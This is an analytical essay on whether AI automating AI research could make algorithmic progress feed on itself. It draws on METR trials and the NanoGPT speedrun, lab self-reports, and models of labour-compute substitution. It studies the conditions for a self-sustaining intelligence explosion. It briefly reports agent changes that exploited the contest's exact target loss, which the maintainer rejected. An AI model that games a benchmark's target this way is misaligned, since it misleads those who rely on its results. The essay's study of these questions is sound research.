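Frontier laboratories rapidly added both researchers and computers in the same years, so we cannot tell from how fast they progressed whether the progress came almost entirely from the researchers or mostly from the extra experiments the computers allowed. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more years of data in which both grew together would not solve it.

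Ryan Greenblatt estimated that algorithmic efficiency for language models improved 3- to 4-fold a year while research hardware grew fourfold and labour grew 1.6-fold. He thought that staff had roughly tripled each year, but he lowered the labour figure to about twofold because he thought the average quality of new hires had fallen. He then allowed for duplicated effort by raising 2 to the power 0.7, which gives 1.6.

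Suppose total research effort is compute^p × labour^(1−p), where p is compute's share of the credit. If p is 0.4, for example, effort grows by a factor of 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or 2.3, each year. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, the returns to research effort are then ln 3.5 / ln 2.3, or about 1.5. Labour's share is 0.6 of that, or 0.9. The last column shows how much efficiency would eventually rise if labour doubled and hardware stayed the same.

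| Compute's share of the credit | Returns to all research effort | Returns to labour alone | Long-run gain from doubling labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 6.3-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.9-fold |
| 2/3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.3-fold |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | none |

All four rows fit Greenblatt's growth rates exactly, but a surge of new researchers would greatly speed up algorithmic progress in the first row and have no effect in the last without more computers.

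Some evidence supports the two middle rows. Greenblatt guessed, partly from informal polls, that researchers with a tenth of their usual compute would make progress about 2.5 times more slowly. That implies a share of 0.4 for compute, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5. Spending suggests a higher share. If laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, an input's share of spending equals its share of the credit for progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, which would leave roughly two-thirds for compute. But spending shows only what laboratories believe each input is worth, and a company that overrates large experiments will also overspend on them.

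The cleanest test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment but recognise that it would be expensive. They suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but these managers choose between staff and compute every year.

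### How many copies could run?

AI could increase research labour far more than hiring can, because training a model takes much more computation than running one copy of it. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. A developer who trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could then use the same machines to generate about 5 million tokens a second. That is enough to run nearly 400,000 copies at ten words a second each, if the machines run models as efficiently as they train them.

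Forethought gives a similar figure for a frontier model in 2025, probably hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson expect this to reach many millions within a few years if developers use efficiency gains to run more copies instead of faster ones. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some research on AI software, but only a small minority work on the most capable models. If each copy were as good as a top researcher, AI would increase the labour available for frontier research by orders of magnitude.

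Suppose the laboratory with constant staff in the earlier example suddenly has a thousand times as many researchers, and then stays at that size. If λ is 0.5, progress is 32 times faster at first. Efficiency improves 143-fold in the first year, 3.7-fold in the second and 2.2-fold in the third. Progress slows, as it did after a single doubling, but the first year still brings about seven years of progress at the original pace. This calculation leaves out both the extra copies that better algorithms would allow and any shortage of compute for experiments, which the section after next takes up.

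Forethought's own guess is much more cautious. It assumes that efficiency now doubles about every six months, and suggests that full automation might cut that to a month or two. This is a three- to sixfold speed-up, so Forethought is assuming either a lot of duplicated effort or other strong limits on what extra labour can do.

### Can the model handle so large a jump?

The Jones model fits economies in which research effort grows slowly. In the US figures that Bloom and colleagues used, research effort took about 70 years to grow 23-fold. A thousandfold increase within a few months is far outside the range of that data, so there is little reason to trust the model's predictions for it.

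The formula also has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. It implies that, as long as λ is above zero, a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers sometimes have to wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next. If steps that nobody can shorten take up a tenth of a project's time, adding researchers can speed it up at most tenfold, no matter how many are added.

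Eth and Davidson defend the general form of the model with evidence from other technologies. For example, the costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, over several decades and several orders of magnitude. They accept that this evidence is indirect, since it concerns production as well as research, and they say the form of the equation is one of the likelier sources of a mistake that would overturn their analysis.

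Even if that defence succeeds, it supports only the ratio λ/β, which governs slow, sustained growth. How much a sudden increase in researchers speeds up progress depends on λ itself. A field with λ and β both at 0.1 has the same returns to research as one with both at 0.5, so the naive method cannot distinguish them. But a thousandfold increase in researchers would double the rate of progress in the first field and multiply it by 32 in the second. The historical estimates therefore omit one of the two numbers that matter most for predicting what happens when AI takes over research.

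### More researchers or better ones?

How much AI copies would add to research depends on how good each one is, as well as how many there are. A million copies of GPT-2 would not help a research team. Forethought acknowledges that the first systems able to do all of the work might be extremely slow. If a system needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect this to be temporary, because better algorithms would quickly reduce the computation needed to run each copy.

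Copies of one model may also duplicate each other's work more than human colleagues do, because they have the same training and probably the same blind spots. The ten-thousandth copy might add little to the work of the first hundred. Estimates of λ based on human researchers, who differ in education and experience, would then be too high for AI copies.

The main reply is that AI researchers can also improve, and improving them may speed up progress more than adding more of them. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory has to quadruple its staff to double its rate of progress. If every existing researcher did the same work twice as fast, progress would also double, but without any extra duplicated work. Better judgement could help even more, because a researcher who can tell which experiments will fail doesn't need to run them.

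Forethought includes quality in the model by converting it into quantity. A new capability counts as a doubling of software if it raises the AI systems' total research output as much as running twice as many copies would. Cunningham and colleagues do something similar with the ECI. On their figures, each extra point on the index is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the weaker model. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so one copy of the newer model would be worth between 11 and about 120 copies of the older one.

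That range rests on the same older estimates of how far inference can replace training compute, which come from tasks other than research. The conversion could be wrong in either direction. Models may improve faster on benchmarks than at choosing good research questions, which would make the newer copy worth less than these figures imply. But if some problems are too hard for weaker researchers, however many there are, no number of older copies would equal the newer one.

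Nobody has observed researchers more capable than the best people, so human history offers little evidence about how research output depends on AI ability. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the form of this relationship is not obvious, because it depends on how much extra intelligence helps research and on how AI systems differ from people. They suggest measuring directly how much more research a laboratory gets done when it adopts a better model.

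## How much do AI tools already speed up the research?

AI tools now write much of the code in AI laboratories, but nobody has published a reliable measurement of how much they speed up algorithmic progress. In a survey from early 2026, technical workers typically estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity. AI agents working alone on a heavily optimised training problem improved it by only 1% to 1.5%. AI tools probably speed up algorithmic progress much less than the self-reports suggest.

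According to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, some observers see the use of AI tools in AI research as the first stage of a loop in which AI improves itself, while others see ordinary tools in work that people still direct.

### From architecture search to AlphaEvolve

Researchers used machines to improve machine learning long before chatbots could write code. In neural architecture search, a program proposes many network designs, scores each one, and uses the scores to choose the next batch. Google researchers used this method to find the basic design of EfficientNet, the network behind the 44-fold gain in image recognition. The search accounts for only part of that gain, because it built its candidates from components that people had invented over the previous seven years. The 44-fold figure also leaves out the computation spent on the search.

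Other researchers trained small networks to act as optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training. These learned optimisers worked in experiments, but developers of large models mostly kept using ones designed by people, such as AdamW.

Both methods search only among options that people defined in advance, whereas a language model can rewrite any program. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

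The effect on training as a whole was much smaller. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put it at a 1% cut in training time, as we would expect if the faster code had taken up about a twentieth of the run. If efficiency triples each year, a 1% saving equals about three days of ordinary progress.

### Timing developers with and without AI

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether a tool makes people work faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran one for METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

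Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

This result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their code extremely well, which probably left AI with less to contribute. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) published these results:

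| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time would make the returning developers about 1.2 times as fast. But both intervals in the second trial include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for a more basic reason. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

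The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than measured. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven more people away. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took.

These problems will get worse as the tools improve, because participants will give up more by working without AI. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure how long open-source developers take to finish a task, not whether AI researchers find better algorithms sooner.

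### Agents against people on one training problem

The NanoGPT speedrun is much closer to algorithmic research. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026. By then, according to METR (2026), the contest credited four recent records to AI agents.

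In July 2026, METR (2026) used the contest to compare how much agents and people improve the result with the same budget. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it.

METR first had to estimate what an improvement costs when people make it. Two prolific contributors said six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% improvement, had taken about 140 hours. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours behind every record, and raised its estimates by 58% because they were too low for those six. The two methods gave 14 to 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

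This cost stayed surprisingly stable while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones model, β was close to zero, so ideas did not get noticeably harder to find. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. The budget covered the cost of running the models and the chips for their experiments. METR retested every claimed gain because training time varies slightly from run to run, so an agent can mistake a lucky run for progress.

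| Model | Gain after retesting | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

The other two models also made real progress. The lowest horizon among the four successful models was $600. By comparison, METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of labour into the contest.

The best agents gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, up to thousands of dollars. An agent that gains 0.2% between $1,000 and $2,000 then needs another $2,000 for the next 0.2%, and $4,000 for the one after that. Each further 1% cost people about the same amount, so they eventually overtook the agents.

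METR asked the contest's maintainer to review the agents' work. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, which accounted for 50% to 60% of the speed-up. The best one was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, an idea it got by checking its logs to see how long each step took. He rejected tricks that depended on the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the network just before reaching that target. He described most of the remaining changes as "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful in other models.

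The dollar figures are much less certain than the gains. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120 if people could make a 1% improvement for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. In either case, the agent improved the training time by about 1.5%.

Some features of the test made it harder for the agents. They had constant access to 32 chips and ran a wasteful number of experiments. These experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would make the same gains cheaper but not much larger. The starting record also contained some improvements by earlier agents, so fewer easy ones were left.

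In other ways the test was easier than real research. The agents had a single number to improve and could test an idea in under two minutes. A laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars on computation to find out whether a new training method works in a large model. It is also unclear whether the companies had trained their models on this contest.

Older benchmarks show a similar pattern. METR notes that in two tests of AI research skills, RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025), agents beat people on small budgets but fell behind on large ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that newer models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems.

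### Why the agents' gains run out

Even if an agent can do better than a person with $1,000, a laboratory can't get ten times the benefit by running it ten times. Cunningham and Shetty explain why by comparing research to picking apples. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply, but it can't reach the high ones, however long it runs.

In their model, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

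remaining = λ · e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements that the agent can find (unrelated to the λ in the Jones model). x_H and x_A are spending on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements. People can find all of the improvements, so x_H appears in both terms, while x_A appears only in the first.

Suppose the agent is capable of finding 30% of the possible improvements. For every $1,000 spent, the agent finds about 63% of the remaining improvements it is capable of finding, while a person finds about 10% of all remaining improvements.

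| Spending | Found by the agent alone | Found by a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $3,000 | 29% | 26% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $3,400. A second agent run of $3,000 would add little more than 1%, because the agent found nearly everything it could in the first run.

The laboratory does best if it stops using the agent well before the horizon, once another dollar would bring the same gain if spent on people. In the example, this happens after it has spent $1,350 on the agent. By then the agent has found improvements that would have cost $2,510 to get from people, so it has saved $1,160. The saving is the same for a $10,000 project and a $10 million one.

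In the usual models, AI makes every researcher more productive, so a better system permanently speeds up progress. Each new system instead brings a one-time jump in the apple-picking model, after which people continue at their old pace until a more capable system arrives.

Cunningham and Shetty support the model with examples in which agents made real but shallow improvements. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, let an agent work for two days on the training code for a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by around 11%. He said the changes were real but not groundbreaking research. In the NanoGPT contest, one AI contribution replaced slow loops with faster library calls and gained about 1.2%. A person contributed Muon, a new optimiser that cut training time by 21% and that developers of very large models have since adopted.

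Turning this into a forecast requires a value for λ, and there is little evidence for one. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one place that agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth about a week of professional work, and in another that they could find about a month's worth. They also expect λ to vary across the field. Agents may find most of the possible improvements to prompts, because they can test a new prompt in minutes. New pre-training methods take more computation to test, so people may have to find most of those.

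The model also leaves out some ways agents could contribute more. A human discovery may create new easy improvements, as when a new optimiser has settings that need tuning. New systems now arrive so often that a series of one-time jumps could look like steadily faster progress. Most importantly, the model treats the agent as a separate worker, but researchers mostly use AI to help with their own work.

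Agents might find more of the harder improvements if they got better at choosing what to try, but the evidence on how well they choose is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues (2025) in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's ideas. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who had AI systems attempt four research projects on their own and found weaknesses in both the systems' judgement and their execution.

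### What workers report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. It asked about speed and value separately, because people may use AI for extra tasks that matter little. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in half an hour instead of ten hours. That is 20 times faster, but it adds little value if she would never have built the chart by hand.

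The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2. One of the three asked how long the same month's work would have taken without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the employer would need as replacements. METR asked one question about other years too, and the median answer was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027.

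There is some reason to doubt the survey's figure for 2025. The first METR trial, which was running in March 2025, found that AI made developers slower. The trial and the survey covered different people and different work, so both results could be right. But the developers in the trial believed that AI had helped them, and the survey's respondents could be mistaken in the same way.

There were other signs of exaggeration. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower answers than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who find AI useful may have been more likely to reply.

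Still, people seem to value the tools highly. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep access to AI for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because it estimated the salaries and partly because nobody had to pay.

The fourfold figure comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks. About 130 employees answered a poll on the company's internal chat. In a separate survey for the card, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher if the company spent three months improving the software around it. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They calculate that even a true fourfold gain would be too small for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

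Surveys are still useful because they are cheap and can reach people inside laboratories who would not join a trial. METR recommends also asking managers, who decide how much to spend on the tools and may judge the benefit more soberly than the people who use them. It also wants to survey the same people again later and compare their forecasts with what they report.

### Figures from inside the laboratories

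AI laboratories have better data than outsiders, but they choose which figures to publish, and most of these measure activity rather than research results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at the company now struggle to review it all, so the bottleneck is now reviewing code rather than writing it.

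The amount of merged code is a poor measure of research output, because an AI system may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and engineers may build things they once wouldn't have thought worth the time. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that it is still informative. He calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of individual researchers at Anthropic.

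Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer to testing research judgement by comparing Claude with human researchers on decisions that come up in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. If this holds up, it weakens the claim that AI can only tune settings. But choosing well at one point in a project that people have already set up is easier than deciding which project to start. Anthropic was also testing its own model.

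The share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding assistance rose 100-fold. This is good evidence that the company's researchers find the tools worth the compute, but it doesn't measure how much the tools speed up research. OpenAI also did not say what the share was. A 100-fold rise could take it from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to half of all research compute, which would mean very different things for the pace of research.

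### How faster coding becomes faster progress

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three quantities that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The figures on code relate mainly to the second.

In this example, a research project takes 40 hours of a person's time. AI makes writing code eight times faster and changes nothing else. The last column also assumes that the researcher spends twice as long reviewing code, because she didn't write it.

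| Work | Hours before AI | Hours with AI | With twice the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Reviewing code | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Designing experiments and interpreting results | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Choosing what to try | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 26 | 34 |

The researcher finishes projects 1.54 times as fast, or only 1.18 times as fast if she has to do the extra review. Even if AI wrote the code instantly and the code needed no extra review, she would be only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 24 hours of work would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic cites its own backlog of code reviews as a textbook example.

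If every project needs a fixed amount of code, as the table assumes, the researcher would produce only 1.54 times as much code per week, far less than the eightfold increase at Anthropic. The company's engineers must therefore be writing more code for each project, or starting projects that consist mostly of code. How much this speeds up research depends on whether the extra code can replace other work. For example, a researcher might spend less time interpreting her results if she builds a tool that plots them automatically.

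A common economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, allows for this kind of substitution. If coding is 40% of the work, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. Output more than doubles whenever coding is more than a third of the work. The same eightfold rise in code could therefore raise research output by 18% to 130%, depending on assumptions that nobody has tested inside a laboratory.

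Researchers who work faster still need computers for their experiments. In one of the cases based on Ryan Greenblatt's estimates, labour accounts for 60% of progress and hardware for 40%. If people get through 1.54 times as much work with the same amount of hardware, progress in that case is 1.54^0.6, or 1.3, times as fast. The last column shows the resulting rate of progress if the rate without AI was threefold a year.

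| Assumption | Output per researcher | Speed of progress | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster coding, twice the review | 1.18 | 1.10 | 3.4-fold |
| Faster coding only | 1.54 | 1.30 | 4.2-fold |
| Extra code replaces other work | 2.3 | 1.65 | 6.1-fold |
| Anthropic's fourfold self-report | 4 | 2.3 | 12-fold |

These are starting rates, and they would fall again if ideas got harder to find and the tools stopped improving. The calculation could also overstate how much hardware limits progress, since AI might help researchers design better experiments or catch bugs before they ruin a large run.

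Published estimates of recent progress differ so widely that they are consistent with every row, so they can't show which row is closest to the truth. METR also points out that this evidence always arrives late, because a research gain becomes visible only after a developer has trained and released a model that uses it. Even then, someone would have to separate AI's contribution from those of new staff and more computers.

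METR suggests a more direct test, which would compare what people achieve for the money they spend on the same optimisation problem with and without AI. Laboratories mostly use AI agents alongside researchers, but nobody has yet run this test on a problem like the NanoGPT speedrun, so what the two can achieve together hasn't been measured.

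## Would AI-driven progress feed on itself, or be held back by computing power?

AI does not yet seem to help research enough for progress to feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point a model gains on the ECI would have to add about 15% to research effort, and that recent models have added at most about 9%. But their inputs are uncertain, and a plausible change to one of them can reverse the result. Even if progress did start to feed on itself, a shortage of computing power for experiments could later hold it back. It is hard to know how soon, because the one attempt to measure this inside AI laboratories produced opposite results under two reasonable assumptions.

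### How the loop works

The loop has three steps:

1. A better algorithm gives a more capable model for the same training compute.
2. The more capable model adds to research effort, because it can do more of the work or do it better.
3. The extra effort produces further improvements in algorithms.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues disagree. Even if AI did all AI research, progress could slow down because each improvement was harder to find than the last. They expect self-sustaining acceleration only if

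returns to research × response of research effort to ability × response of ability to efficiency > 1

Each of these numbers is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose the three values, in order, are 2, 0.5 and 0.8. A 10% gain in efficiency then raises ability by 8%, which raises research effort by 4%, which eventually raises efficiency by another 8%. The next round adds 6.4%, and the gains keep shrinking. If the last value were 1.2, the first 10% gain would lead to gains of 12% and then 14.4%, and progress would keep speeding up.

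Better algorithms also let a lab run more copies of a model on the same machines. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an additional feedback loop, which could make progress feed on itself even if the main loop were slightly too weak to do so alone. They think this additional loop is weak at present, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT test made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

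### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They put the response of ability to efficiency at 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 ECI points.

They have almost no evidence on how much research effort rises with ability, so they calculate how large this response, ε, would have to be. Since 1 × ε × 6.5 must exceed 1, ε must exceed 0.15, which means each ECI point has to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

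For comparison, they take the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported and assume that AI gave no uplift when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, 16 points earlier. If the uplift grew evenly over those 16 points, it grew by ln 4 / 16, or about 9%, per point. The product of the three numbers is then 0.56, well short of 1.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last row is hypothetical.

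| Assumption | Needed per point | Estimated per point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency improves tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Uplift is twofold, not fourfold | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Labour accounts for 60% of research effort | 15% | 5% | 0.34 |
| Uplift doubled over the last 4 points | 15% | 17% | 1.1 |

The tenfold rate is Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review. Using it raises the returns to research from 1 to 2.1, so the loop passes the test. But it fits poorly with the other inputs. If a tenfold efficiency gain adds 15 points, better methods alone would have added 15 points a year at that rate. Claude Opus 4.8 came out more than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored only 16 points higher, and some of that gain presumably came from extra training compute. Either efficiency improved less than tenfold a year, or each efficiency gain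 adds fewer points than Cunningham and colleagues assume. In both cases, the amount needed per point goes back up towards 15%.

The 9% is probably too high as an average, because the fourfold figure is a self-report and people are only one input to research. But there could still have been a recent rise that the average doesn't show. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to increase over time, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If most of the uplift came with the newest models, the loop could be much stronger now than it was on average.

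Spending data could provide an independent estimate of how much each ECI point adds to research effort. According to the older estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, each point is worth 16% to 35% more copies of an AI researcher. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, the effect of those extra copies on research effort depends on the share of its budget it spends on running AI researchers. For research effort to rise 15% per point, that share would have to be at least half, but no laboratory has published it.

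The returns to research are just as hard to estimate, because the naive method relies on a period of fairly steady growth. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that if AI suddenly adds a lot of labour, limits on parallel work could delay the acceleration, even if historical returns are high enough to produce it.

### How a shortage of experiments could stop it

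The test above assumes, for now, that how strongly research effort responds to ability stays fixed. That response could weaken as AI labour becomes plentiful, because the laboratory would run short of something else, most likely compute for experiments.

Experiments already use most of the computation that AI laboratories devote to research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of this computation for final training runs in 2024 and 90% for experiments (including any training that did not directly shape a public product). They cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. At OpenAI's ratio, cancelling every final training run would have allowed only about 11% more experiments.

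Whether this matters depends on how well extra labour can make up for a lack of experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. They often use the CES formula, which stands for "constant elasticity of substitution":

pace of progress = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour and K is experiment compute, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight a is how important labour is today, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if ρ is positive and complements if it is negative.

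With a negative ρ, progress has a maximum speed, because the L^ρ term shrinks towards zero as L grows. If K stays at 1 and the two weights are equal, the pace approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast as today.

| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
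| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's earlier analysis of returns to research, discusses this argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI had used an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, which gives a maximum of about 6. Progress would also slow near the maximum, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort could hardly grow.

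The weights matter almost as much as ρ. If compute has a weight of 0.4, as Greenblatt's informal polls suggested, the maximum for ρ = −0.2 is 98. If its weight is two-thirds, as spending suggests, the maximum is only 7.6. A figure like 32 is best read as an example, because nobody has measured ρ or the weights well.

### Opposite results from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour and compute replace each other in AI research. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Laboratories should therefore have started using far more compute per researcher if labour and compute are good substitutes, but the ratio should have changed much less if they are complements.

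Their data consist of 27 yearly observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and the price of computation from the cost of renting chips. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

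They fitted two versions of the model. The compute version counts all research computation equally. The frontier version counts only the experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest model, so a laboratory needs more computation for research as its models grow.

| Data used | σ, compute version | σ, frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
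| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price adjusted for better algorithms | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two versions disagree because computation got cheaper while experiments near the frontier got more expensive. Laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the compute version, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as we'd expect with substitutes. In the frontier version, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive because they could not do without it.

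If labour and compute are substitutes, algorithms can improve explosively whenever the returns to research are above 1. If they are complements and experiment compute is fixed, explosive improvement requires that each discovery make the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, and point out that if it were true, human researchers alone could cause the explosion.

Neither estimate is reliable. The estimate of −0.10 is impossible in the model, where σ cannot be negative, although it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly data on research computation, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computation, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That ratio differs greatly from the nine-to-one ratio in the Epoch AI estimate,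 probably in part because the two sources count experiments differently.

An error in the ratio would not change σ if the ratio stayed constant over time, but a change in the ratio could. Assuming a constant ratio is especially awkward for the frontier version, because it implies that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, so the result comes mostly from changes in headcount.

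The compute version is also less robust than the main result suggests. Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, as better chips do, and when Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price of compute for this, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the adjusted results qualitatively similar, but σ has dropped below 1, which changes the inputs from substitutes to complements. Even then, the bottleneck might hardly matter, because with σ this close to 1 and equal weights on the inputs, the maximum speed would be about 300 times today's.

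### Could AI researchers make do with fewer experiments?

Davidson thinks economists' estimates make the bottleneck look too severe. Most of these estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas full automation could change it a thousandfold or more. They also tend to cover short periods. If a factory suddenly doubled its staff, people would get in each other's way at first, but over several years the factory could reorganise to make better use of them. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks.

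The estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times as fast.

Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both inputs in the CES formula doubles research effort whatever the value of ρ. Complementarity no longer stops the feedback loop, because neither input is fixed.

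The usual answer is that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms do not let them run more of these experiments on fixed hardware. The resulting models are more capable, but each experiment still takes the same share of the machines.

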